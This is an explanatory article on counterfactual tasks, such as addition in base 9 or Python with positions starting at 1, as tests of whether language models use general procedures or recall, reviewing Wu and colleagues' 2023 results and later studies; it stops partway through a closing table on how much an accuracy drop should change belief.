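# Can counterfactual tests show what large language models reason with?

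## What is a counterfactual task, and what is it meant to reveal?

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one of its rules changed. Addition in base 9, for example, works like ordinary addition, except that the digits stop at 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Researchers give a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, both the ordinary and the altered version of a task and compare its accuracy. Many people read a large drop on the altered version as evidence that the model lacks a general method and relies on memory or on procedures that work only under the ordinary rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on eleven such pairs and found that accuracy was almost always lower on the altered version.

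The *default task* is the ordinary version, under the conditions that writers usually assume. The *counterfactual gap* is accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on its counterfactual version. A model that got 98% of sums right in base 10 and 60% in base 9 would have a gap of 38 percentage points.

A "counterfactual" condition here is one that is less common than the default. Wu and colleagues did not look for conditions outside human experience or try to guarantee that they were absent from a model's training data. Programmers routinely use bases 8 and 16, for example.

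### What a language model is, and what it reasons with

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text, its training data, and uses them to continue text it is given. Its input and output are made of tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rare word or a group of digits. Given "27 + 62 =", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

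During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's network whenever its predictions are wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the network develops internal representations in the process, which are patterns of activity that stand for features of the input. Programmers don't write these representations by hand, so no line of code shows how a model adds.

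Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. For the sum above, it might contain "7 plus 2 is 9". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so the steps can affect the answer, and a longer chain gives the model more computation before it answers.

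A model "reasons with" the procedures and internal representations that cause its answer. This definition leaves open whether the model understands or experiences anything. A chain of thought can be among the causes, but it may omit something that decided the answer. Some researchers use "reasoning" more strictly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the intermediate results.

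### One sum in two bases

Take 27 + 62. In base 10 the answer is 89, and in base 9 it is 100. The columns show why:

| Column | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 7 + 2 makes nine | write 9, carry nothing | write 0, carry 1 |
| Left: 2 + 6 makes eight, plus any carry | write 8 | eight plus one makes nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| New column | none | write 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

Wu and colleagues express the general idea as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), where *f* is the task, *x* the input and *w* the conditions, which they call a world. Here *f* is addition, *x* is the pair 27 and 62, and *w* is the base. A counterfactual test changes *w*, whereas an ordinary test with fresh questions changes only *x*.

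Wrong answers can be informative too. A model that answers 89 in the base-9 version has probably ignored the condition, since 9 is not a digit in base 9. An answer of 90 suggests that the model correctly carried at nine in the right-hand column, but wrote the left-hand column's total of nine as a 9 instead of carrying again. Adding the numbers as if they were in base 10 and then converting only the total would give 108. These are only hints, because an answer of 90 could also be a slip. A pattern across several hundred sums is much better evidence than any single answer.

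The right answer is ambiguous as well. Instead of working through the columns in base 9, a model could convert to base 10, add there and convert back:

- 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7, or 25 in base 10.
- 62 in base 9 is 6 × 9 + 2, or 56 in base 10.
- 25 + 56 = 81, which is 1 × 81 + 0 × 9 + 0, and so 100 in base 9.

This route is valid, but it requires a base-10 addition plus three conversions, so there are more steps at which an error can occur. Wu and colleagues raise the same difficulty about one of their music tasks, in which the model must name a given note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often find the note in the usual key first and then transpose it. The task would be harder in the unusual key for a model that worked this way, and its errors might reflect the extra step. They add that needing the extra step could itself be a sign that the model depends on the usual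 key.

At least one language model takes a detour of this sort. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight in base 10 to get 14, then maps 14 to February, rather than counting around a cycle of twelve. On months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the researchers could still extract the correct sum (here, 30) from its internal state in 63% of attempts. In those cases the model added correctly but failed to turn the sum back into the right month.

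Wu and colleagues took two precautions in designing the test. They kept only sums whose answers differ between base 9 and base 10, since some sums have the same answer in both. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in either base because no column reaches nine. They also gave each model a *comprehension check*, a simpler question that tests whether the model has understood the altered condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 78 is 79 in base 10 but 80 in base 9. If a model gets this right and still fails at addition, a misread instruction is less likely to explain the failure.

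### Three ways to arrive at 89

Suppose a model answers 89 in base 10. At least three different things could have happened inside it.

A model that correctly adds two-digit numbers in base 10 may have used *recall*, producing an answer stored from training. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a complete table of their sums would be small. Or the model may have followed a *default-specific procedure*, which works only under the default conditions. An example is a routine for column addition with "carry at ten" built into it. Unlike a stored table, it can add numbers that nobody has added before, but it can't add in a different base. A *general procedure* takes the base as an input, along with the two numbers, and carries when a column's sum reaches that base. Converting the numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the sum back also counts as a general procedure,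 even though the addition step is default-specific.

The three candidates lead to different expectations:

| | A sum from training, base 10 | A new sum, base 10 | 27 + 62 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | right | wrong | wrong, unless training supplied this answer too |
| Default-specific procedure | right | right | wrong |
| General procedure | right | right | right |

New questions under the default rules can show whether a model is recalling answers or using a procedure, but not whether that procedure is general or tailored to those rules. Counterfactual tasks are meant to show which kind of procedure it is by altering the rules. Wu and colleagues predict that, if the default and altered versions of a task are about equally hard, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both, while a model with a tailored procedure should do worse on the altered one.

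Real models probably won't fit the table neatly. One model can use recall for 20 + 20, a default-specific procedure for most other sums, and a general procedure when the question names a base. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe research on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A single network can contain both a highly general algorithm and a more limited one, and the limited one can interfere with the general one. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

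A gap can mean something different when a model mixes a general procedure with stored knowledge. A model might have a general procedure that gets 80% of sums right in any base, and stored knowledge of base 10 that corrects most of the rest, raising its base-10 score to 98%. The general procedure still produces most of the correct answers in both versions, and the 18-point gap measures only how much extra help the model gets in base 10. Accuracy figures alone would not distinguish this model from one that has a weaker general procedure and uses it only when necessary. Nwadike and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks in general, that a final score does not reveal which kind of process produced the answers.

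### Competence and performance

Most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, at least under time pressure, but few people would conclude that these adults cannot add. People usually explain this with a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. People who lose track of a long sentence or make a slip of the tongue still know the grammar. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to their own test, suggesting that humans have the competence to work under new conditions but may need enough time to show it.

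Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence without referring to knowledge, so the distinction can apply to a language model whether or not the model "knows" anything in Chomsky's sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material may fail out of nerves. Similarly, a model that recalls 89 from a stored table gets the right answer without being competent at addition, while another might have a general procedure for any base and still write 90 because it mishandled a carry. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models readily say that a good score may hide a lack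 of competence but seldom consider that a bad score may hide competence.

This is a fair complaint, but the distinction can also be abused. If any failure can be blamed on imperfect conditions, no result can count against a model's competence. A claim of hidden competence is credible when someone can identify what interfered with the model's performance, and more credible when removing it raises the score.

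A test of competence must also specify how broad an ability it measures. Two-digit addition in base 9, addition in any base, and arithmetic as a whole are different targets. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring competence over a family of problems that can grow more complex while requiring the same ability. On this view, a model can improve its score by succeeding over a wider range of the family without being competence-complete across all of it.

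### Other things that "counterfactual" can mean

The word has at least two other uses in research on language models, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

In computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual is a what-if question about a particular event that has already happened. Suppose someone added 27 and 62 and wrote down 100. What would they have written if the second number had been 63? Answering takes three steps. The first, which Pearl calls abduction, is to infer the hidden facts of the case from what happened. Here, the person must have been using base nine, because it is the only base in which the sum is 100. The second step, intervention, is to replace 62 with 63 and leave everything else unchanged. The third, prediction, is to work out the new sum in base nine, which is 101.

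In a counterfactual task with altered rules, the question states the new rule, such as that the base is nine, so the solver can go straight to the sum without inferring anything. For this reason, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object to calling such tasks tests of counterfactual reasoning. They name the benchmark of Wu and colleagues as an example, though they grant that many studies of this type never set out to test causal counterfactual reasoning. Their own questions were about short computer programs with a hidden variable. Strong models of 2025, such as o4-mini, were 25 to 40% less accurate when they had to infer the variable than when the question revealed it. A good score on base-9 addition is therefore no guide to how well a model handles Pearl's kind of question, or the other way round.

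The remaining use of "counterfactual" refers to *activation interventions*, in which researchers change a model's internal state during a run and observe how its output changes. Feucht and colleagues, for example, record part of the model's state while it processes "six months after October" and insert it into a run on "two months after April". If that part encodes the starting month, the answer should become December, two months after October. They call the prompt that supplies the inserted state the counterfactual one, although it follows the usual calendar rules. These experiments provide evidence about which procedure a model uses, but they change the model's internal state rather than the task.

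"Probing" causes similar confusion, because researchers use it both for tests with altered tasks and for work on a model's internals. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives models counting problems and scores what they write. For Feucht and colleagues, probes are small mathematical functions that read a quantity, such as a sum, from the model's activations. They then use these probes to change the activations. When researchers say they "probed" a model's arithmetic with counterfactuals, the reader has to check whether they changed the question or the model's activations.

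## What did the first counterfactual experiments find?

Once a test is public, its questions or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data. Because of this contamination, a high score may come from recall. Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of searching for questions no model had seen. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four did worse on most of the altered tasks, and GPT-4, usually the strongest, often lost half its accuracy or more. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores describe early 2023 technology.

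### From a formula to a prediction

Wu and colleagues write the correct answer as *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) and the model's answer as *h*(*f*, *w*, *x*). The model receives a prompt that states the task, the question and the world, and *h* is approximately the output to which it gives the highest probability. Its accuracy in a world is the share of questions on which *h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) equals *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*). Wu and colleagues predict that a model using a general procedure would show almost no gap in accuracy between the two worlds. This assumes that the task is about equally hard in both, which they tried to arrange but admit they could not always guarantee.

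The comprehension checks described the altered rule in the same words as the main tasks. For addition, the check asked the model for the number after a given one, with 200 questions in each base. Half used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, which require a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, which don't. A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still get the second half right, so a score of 50% in base 8 or 9 doesn't show that the model understood the base.

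The prompts contained no solved examples. For nearly every task, the researchers tested one prompt that asked for the answer directly and another that added "Let's think step by step", which leads a model to write a chain of thought.

### Addition in five bases

Each model answered 1,000 two-digit sums per base. These are the percentages correct:

| Model and prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
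|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5, comprehension check | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude 1.3, direct | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
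| Claude 1.3, step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Claude 1.3, comprehension check | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM-2, direct | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-2, step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| PaLM-2, comprehension check | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

GPT-4 provides the best evidence. When it worked step by step, it was about 60 percentage points less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, although it passed 90% of the comprehension checks in base 9. Claude and PaLM-2 scored close to 50% on those checks and close to zero on the sums. A model that always added in base 10 would produce both results, because the researchers had removed every sum with the same answer in the two bases. Wu and colleagues argue that a fall from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy still points to procedures tied to base 10. But for these two models, failing to understand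 the instruction to use base 9 would explain the scores just as well.

Asking models to work step by step had mixed effects. It helped GPT-4 in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered its score in base 8 by 22 points, and PaLM-2 lost 16 points even in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that the request may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one. Alternatively, the model may have memorised answers it cannot derive, in which case writing out the steps would introduce errors.

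They also gave GPT-4 longer sums. When it worked step by step, its accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% with two digits to 83.4% with four, while in base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6% and in base 16 from 74.0% to 9.1%. The researchers attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. GPT-4 can hardly have memorised the answers, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but a procedure for adding columns that is specific to base 10 would fit the results. Compounding errors might also explain part of the pattern. If a four-digit sum is like two two-digit sums that must both be right, the expected accuracy in base 9 is 38.6% squared, or 14.9%, close to the actual 14.6%. The same calculation predicts 55% in base 16, far above the actual 9.1%, so something else must have lowered accuracy there.

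### What worked examples changed

The researchers then put up to 16 solved sums before each question, with every column worked out in words. GPT-4's accuracy, by number of examples, was:

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

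With 16 examples, the gap disappeared in base 8 and shrank to 11 to 13 points in the other three bases. A single example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect that letters caused the drop, since only these two bases use them as digits.

They thought more examples were unlikely to close the remaining gaps, because the gains were levelling off. This was clearest in base 9, where the last eight examples added only 2.6 points, compared with 7.3 in base 11.

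The scores don't show whether GPT-4 already had a usable procedure that the plain question failed to trigger or picked one up from the examples. In either case, GPT-4 could do more in base 9 than the original 60-point gap suggested.

### Python with positions that start at 1

In the programming language Python, the first item of a list is at position 0. The researchers invented a language called ThonPy, which is identical except that positions start at 1, as in the languages MATLAB and R. One of their programs adds up the even numbers at odd positions in a list. For the list [4, 88], it returns 88 in Python, because 88 is at position 1. In ThonPy, 4 is at position 1, so it returns 4.

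In one task, the models had to predict what a program would print, in 113 cases where Python and ThonPy give different results. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 58.4% in Python to 18.6% in ThonPy when it answered directly, and from 73.5% to 24.8% when it worked step by step. In the other task, the models wrote programs themselves. On the 53 problems where a standard Python solution would fail in ThonPy, GPT-4 succeeded on a single attempt 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. With ten attempts, these figures rose to 93.3% and 64.9%, so GPT-4 could write a correct ThonPy program for many of the problems it usually got wrong.

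In the comprehension check, the models had to give the results of very short expressions, such as the character at position 4 of "qrstu" (*t* in ThonPy, *u* in Python). Working step by step, GPT-4 got 90.9% of these right, Claude 37.3% and GPT-3.5 25.9%. Because the two weaker models mostly failed this check of the new rule, their failures on whole programs are little evidence about their general programming ability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check is not fully separate from the task, because it also requires working out what code returns.

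Even GPT-4's 90.9% leaves some doubt, because a short check uses the rule once and a program may use it many times. If each use independently succeeded 90.9% of the time, ten uses in a row would all succeed only 39% of the time.

### Chess openings and retuned guitars

In the chess task, the models judged whether a four-move opening was legal. The altered game swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. Suppose White and Black each advance the king's pawn, and White then moves a bishop to e2. The bishop move is legal in ordinary chess, because the pawn's advance opened a path for it, but illegal in the altered game, where White's pawns still block both bishops.

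GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 50.0% when it answered directly and from 87.8% to 53.6% when it reasoned step by step, although it always named the new starting squares correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Each opening was legal in exactly one of the two games, so if GPT-4 had kept applying the ordinary rules as accurately as it did in the default version, it would have scored about 12% with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was therefore not just ignoring the swap. It may have been unable to work out the consequences, or it may have given nearly the same answer every time, which would also produce a score near 50%.

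In the guitar task, the models had to say where to press the strings to play a chord. Each fret raises a string by one semitone, so the note E is at the seventh fret on a string tuned to A but at the fourth if the player retunes that string to C. On 120 chords, GPT-4's direct answers were right 47.5% of the time in standard tuning, 22.5% in drop-D, a popular alternative, and 1.7% with two strings retuned. When it worked step by step, it scored 42.5%, 25.8% and 10.0%. As a comprehension check, the models named the notes at given frets, and GPT-4 made no mistakes when it worked step by step. PaLM-2 scored only 0.8% on the chords in standard tuning, so its score could hardly fall in the other tunings.

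The gap between ordinary and counterfactual performance can shrink because a model gets worse at the ordinary task, as partly happened in the ukulele version. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 39.8% of chords right in standard tuning and 1.9% when one string was tuned a tone higher. When it worked step by step, it got 20.4% and 16.7%. The gap fell from 38 percentage points to 4, and about half of that change came from lower accuracy in standard tuning.

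### The other six tasks

GPT-4's percentage scores on the remaining tasks are below, with a range for tasks that had several altered versions. The comprehension scores are for the altered rules, with step-by-step prompting where the researchers used it.

| Task | Altered condition | Direct, default → altered | Step by step, default → altered | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sentence's main verb and subject | English with a different word order | 88 → 63–68 | 76 → 66–70 | 95–100 |
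| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises that defy common sense | 93.8 → 74.1 | 98.8 → 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 79 → 6–57 | 98 → 9–71 | 100 |
| Write code that draws an object | Object upside down or rotated | 82 → 53–59 | 86 → 47–52 | 87–99 |
| Name a note in a famous melody | A different key | 48.2 → 20.4 | 64.3 → 44.9 | 94.3 |
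| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One of the matching rules inverted | 100 → 21 | 100 → 61 | 96 |

Accuracy dropped most on the room task. The prompt gave the coordinates for each direction, and GPT-4 repeated them correctly every time. But with east and west swapped, it placed all three objects correctly in 23% of rooms when it worked step by step. With the directions rotated by 180 degrees, it scored 9%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. A score below chance suggests a systematic error, such as falling back on the usual directions.

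In the drawing task, much of the drop in performance came from orientation. Human judges accepted 93.1% of GPT-4's ordinary, step-by-step drawings of objects that have a right way up, such as a house, but only 21 to 44% of the altered ones. For objects with no right way up, the acceptance rate fell from 76.2% to between 58 and 70%. GPT-4 often drew the object but failed to turn it, although it usually turned a test line in the same picture correctly.

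The logic result warrants some caution because Wu and colleagues chose the 81 problems so that GPT-4 already believed the premises and its opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore do well on the default version by judging whether the conclusion sounded true, without following the argument. This no longer helped once the premises were rewritten.

In a few cases, models did better on the altered task than on the original. Claude, answering directly, found verbs and subjects more accurately in all five altered word orders (56 to 65%) than in normal English (55%). PaLM-2, working step by step, placed objects correctly in 95% of rooms with north and south swapped, compared with 84% with the usual directions.

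### Why the researchers settled on a continuum

The models did better than chance on most altered tasks, which would be hard to explain if they had only stored answers to the default versions. Wu and colleagues did not conclude from their results that the models only recite.

Default and counterfactual accuracy also tended to rise and fall together. In SET, for example, the researchers made the task harder by revealing fewer cards of the trio. As the number of cards to find went from one to three, GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 24% to 15% under the normal rules, and from 61% to 6% to 3% under the altered ones. Models that were better at a default task were usually better at its altered version. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the reasoning carries over from the default task to the altered one, which is why they place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. They also say ordinary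 tests remain useful, since a good default score often predicts a good counterfactual one.

The correlation is limited evidence for a general procedure, because both versions of SET require a model to read a list of twelve cards and keep track of their features. Difficulty with that would lower both scores even if the model applied the matching rules differently in each. The room task is also an exception to the pattern. Working step by step, GPT-4 had the highest default score and the largest drop, while PaLM-2 was the least affected by the changes.

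Wu and colleagues also answer the objection that their result is trivial because any model does best on what it has seen most. They argue that a good learner should learn the general idea of addition from many base-10 examples and apply it to other bases. On this view, the gap measures how far the models fell short of that.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the eleven tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how far the gap has closed. Several studies cover parts of the question.

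In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the arithmetic data to test newer models. They scored the answers with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missing items. GPT-5 scored 82.7 on the outcomes under the changed base, o4-mini 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's accuracy in 2023, because the researchers recast each sum as a problem about causes and effects and supplied part of the analysis. They also reported no matching score for the default base, so the gap between the two conditions cannot be calculated.

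Small models did show a large gap on a different set of tasks. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions had contrary-to-fact rules, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Such training evidently doesn't remove the gap by itself, at least in models of this size.

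Accuracy on a single attempt can also miss large differences between models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. In the 2023 addition test, each model had only one attempt per prompt.

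How a reasoning model begins its chain of thought can also affect its performance. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave the original addition prompt, in base 7, to small models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. By default, these models mostly worked without checking their steps. Forcing the chain of thought to begin with a word such as "Okay" led them to check and revise their steps, and improved performance by up to 60%.

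One example is 66 + 50, which is 146 in base 7. An 8-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that 6 + 5 is eleven, which in base 7 means writing 4 and carrying 1, but then answered 116, the sum in base 10. When its chain of thought began with "Okay", it solved the problem by two methods and got 146 both times.

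## When does a drop in accuracy count against general reasoning?

The small model that answered 116 at first and 146 later was able to add in base 7, at least sometimes. Anyone who had seen only the wrong answer might have concluded that it was not. Written out in full, the argument from a counterfactual gap to the lack of a general procedure runs as follows:

1. A model with a general procedure for a task does about equally well on the default and the counterfactual version, provided that the next three statements are true.
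2. The two versions are equally hard.
3. The model understood the altered condition.
4. Nothing else that affects accuracy differs between the versions.
5. Accuracy was lower on the counterfactual version.
6. Therefore, the model lacks a general procedure for the task.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but accuracy figures show only that accuracy fell. Researchers have to support the other premises separately.

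Wu and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, that the models' ability depends at least partly on behaviour tied to the default conditions. This is easier to defend because it allows for a model that has a general procedure but also gets some help from stored knowledge in base 10. It still depends on the premises about difficulty, understanding and other differences. If the altered task were simply harder, a drop in accuracy would not be evidence of behaviour tied to the default conditions.

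### Having a procedure and using it well

The opening premise assumes that a model with a general procedure will use it properly in both versions. Yetman (2025) gives a reason to doubt this in *Representation in large language models*, arguing that the same internal representation can produce robust success or robust failure, depending on the algorithm that uses it. A behaviour is robust in this sense if small changes in the surrounding conditions don't disturb it. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, even if the map is accurate.

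GPT-4's below-chance score on the room task after a 180-degree rotation could be a failure of this kind. The model might have represented the room's layout correctly and then applied the wrong directions to it. Defining a general procedure to include the correct use of the altered condition avoids the problem, because it makes the premise almost true by definition. But it also makes the conclusion less interesting, since a model would then "lack a general procedure" if any part of the process went wrong.

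### Are the two versions equally hard?

Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 uses one more digit symbol than base 10, which could make it harder. Base 9 uses one fewer, but its sums are longer on average.

Differences in answer length can't explain much of GPT-4's 60-point gap. Of all pairs of two-digit numbers, 60% have a three-digit sum in base 10 and 61% in base 9. Removing the sums that have the same answer in both bases raises the base-9 share to about 81%, because all of those sums have two-digit answers. But working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of base-10 sums right, so even if all its mistakes were on three-digit sums, it got about 97% of those right. The number of digits in the base doesn't explain the scores either, since GPT-4 did better in base 16, which has the most digits, than in base 9 or 11.

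This calculation assumes that the model adds column by column in the given base, without the extra steps of converting to base 10 and back.

A model can also do the melody task directly or with an extra step. In the key of C, "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" begins C C G G A A. A model could store the tune as scale positions, 1 1 5 5 6 6, and name the fifth note as directly in the key of D, where the sixth note of the scale is B, as in C. A model that stores note names has to retrieve A and then move it up a tone.

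GPT-4, working step by step, named 64.3% of notes correctly in the usual key and 44.9% in other keys. If it first found each note in the usual key and then transposed it, with independent errors in the two steps, a 70% success rate at transposing would account for the entire gap. In the comprehension check, GPT-4 named the notes of the new scale correctly 94.3% of the time. If it transposed notes equally reliably, its score in other keys would have been about 61%. The extra step explains the whole gap only if transposing is much harder than naming the notes of a scale. Researchers could check this by testing transposition alone.

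How hard a version is depends on the procedure the solver uses, which is what the test is supposed to reveal. So researchers can't fully establish in advance that the versions are equally hard, but they can work out which procedures would make them unequal and by how much.

### Did the model understand the new condition?

Wu and colleagues call their comprehension checks heuristic because they judged by intuition that each check was simpler than the task. A model that passes a check may still stop applying the rule partway through a longer problem.

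A failed check is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues argue that when a model passes the check under default conditions but fails it under altered ones, the failure is itself evidence of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the default conditions too specifically. They may be right, but the failure is then evidence about a different ability from the one the main task tests. Claude 1.3 could not reliably name the next number in base 9. This suggests that its way of counting was tied to base 10, but it doesn't show how well the model would have added if it had understood the base.

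A good score can also be misleading if the model undid the altered condition instead of reasoning under it. In the logic task, the researchers sometimes made premises false by replacing a word, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model that had memorised the original problem could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and give the stored answer. Wu and colleagues found no good way to prevent this, and suggest it may explain the fairly high accuracy on the altered logic problems. ThonPy is less open to this shortcut. Subtracting 1 from every position would turn some ThonPy programs into Python, but it would break programs that use dictionaries, which look items up by label instead of position. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a general procedure when a simple substitution turns the altered task back into the default one.

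### What else might differ?

Millière and Rathkopf, whose article appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring factors that can lower a model's performance despite its competence. They discuss three kinds:

- Auxiliary demands are things that a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. An example is the need to treat the letter A as a number in base 11.
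- Computational limits restrict how much work the model can do before it answers. Such a limit may have held back GPT-4's direct answers in base 9, which were less accurate than its step-by-step ones.
- Interference occurs when stored knowledge or another process disrupts a correct procedure. The base-7 answer of 116, which followed correct working, may be an example.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not have given the models enough opportunity to work through the problems. But they argue that worked examples can be seen as providing more opportunity, and that a sizeable gap in accuracy remained even with the examples, although the examples removed most of the gap in base 9.

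### Why a failed prediction does not locate the error

The prediction of equal accuracy comes from several assumptions together, so a drop shows only that at least one of them is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) described the same problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton had proposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, and that materials attract and repel them as they pass through. This theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's measurements showed that it travels more slowly in water.

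Duhem accepted that Foucault's result refuted Newton's system as a whole. But the fault might have been in Newton's assumptions about how matter acts on projectiles of light, not in the idea that light is made of projectiles. Duhem thought physicists could have built another projectile theory that agreed with the experiment if they had cared to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem limited this claim to physics. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, not Duhem, later made the stronger claim that a scientist can always save a favoured hypothesis by changing enough of the others. Duhem's weaker point applies wherever a prediction depends on several assumptions, including in tests of language models. A model could therefore have a general procedure despite a drop in accuracy, but showing that it does takes further evidence.

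### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss a more cautious form of the argument, which they call the robustness strategy. They are philosophers interested in whether language models have minds, and critics often use this strategy to argue that a model lacks some mental ability. It has three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that ability is sufficient.
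2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Their example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor starts to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the questions. In the same way, GPT-4's failures in base 9 would make us less sure that its near-perfect score in base 10 came from a general procedure.

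Much depends on what is sufficient to solve a problem. Being able to add in any base isn't sufficient in base 11, since the solver must also know that A stands for ten. Grzankowski and colleagues object that a failure doesn't count against an ability if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that ability. Their example is models that miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception, which would be little evidence of whether the model can count.

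They also point out that people make predictable mistakes on altered versions of familiar questions. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar error with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died.

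Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people get the Moses question wrong, and models the surgeon riddle, because a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly. No one concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason about what a question presupposes, so the surgeon riddle alone shouldn't settle whether models can. They acknowledge that the comparison is only suggestive, because similar errors can have different causes.

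### How much should a drop change our minds?

Probabilities show how the strength of the evidence varies, which the phrase "equally good explanation" can obscure. Suppose, using figures only for illustration, that we begin with even odds on whether a model has a general procedure for a task, and then see a drop in accuracy.

| Test | Chance of a drop without a general procedure | Chance of a drop with one | Belief, after a drop, that the model has none |
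|---|---|---|---|
| No serious auxiliary demand | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.2) = 83% |
| An added auxiliary demand | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.7) = 58% |

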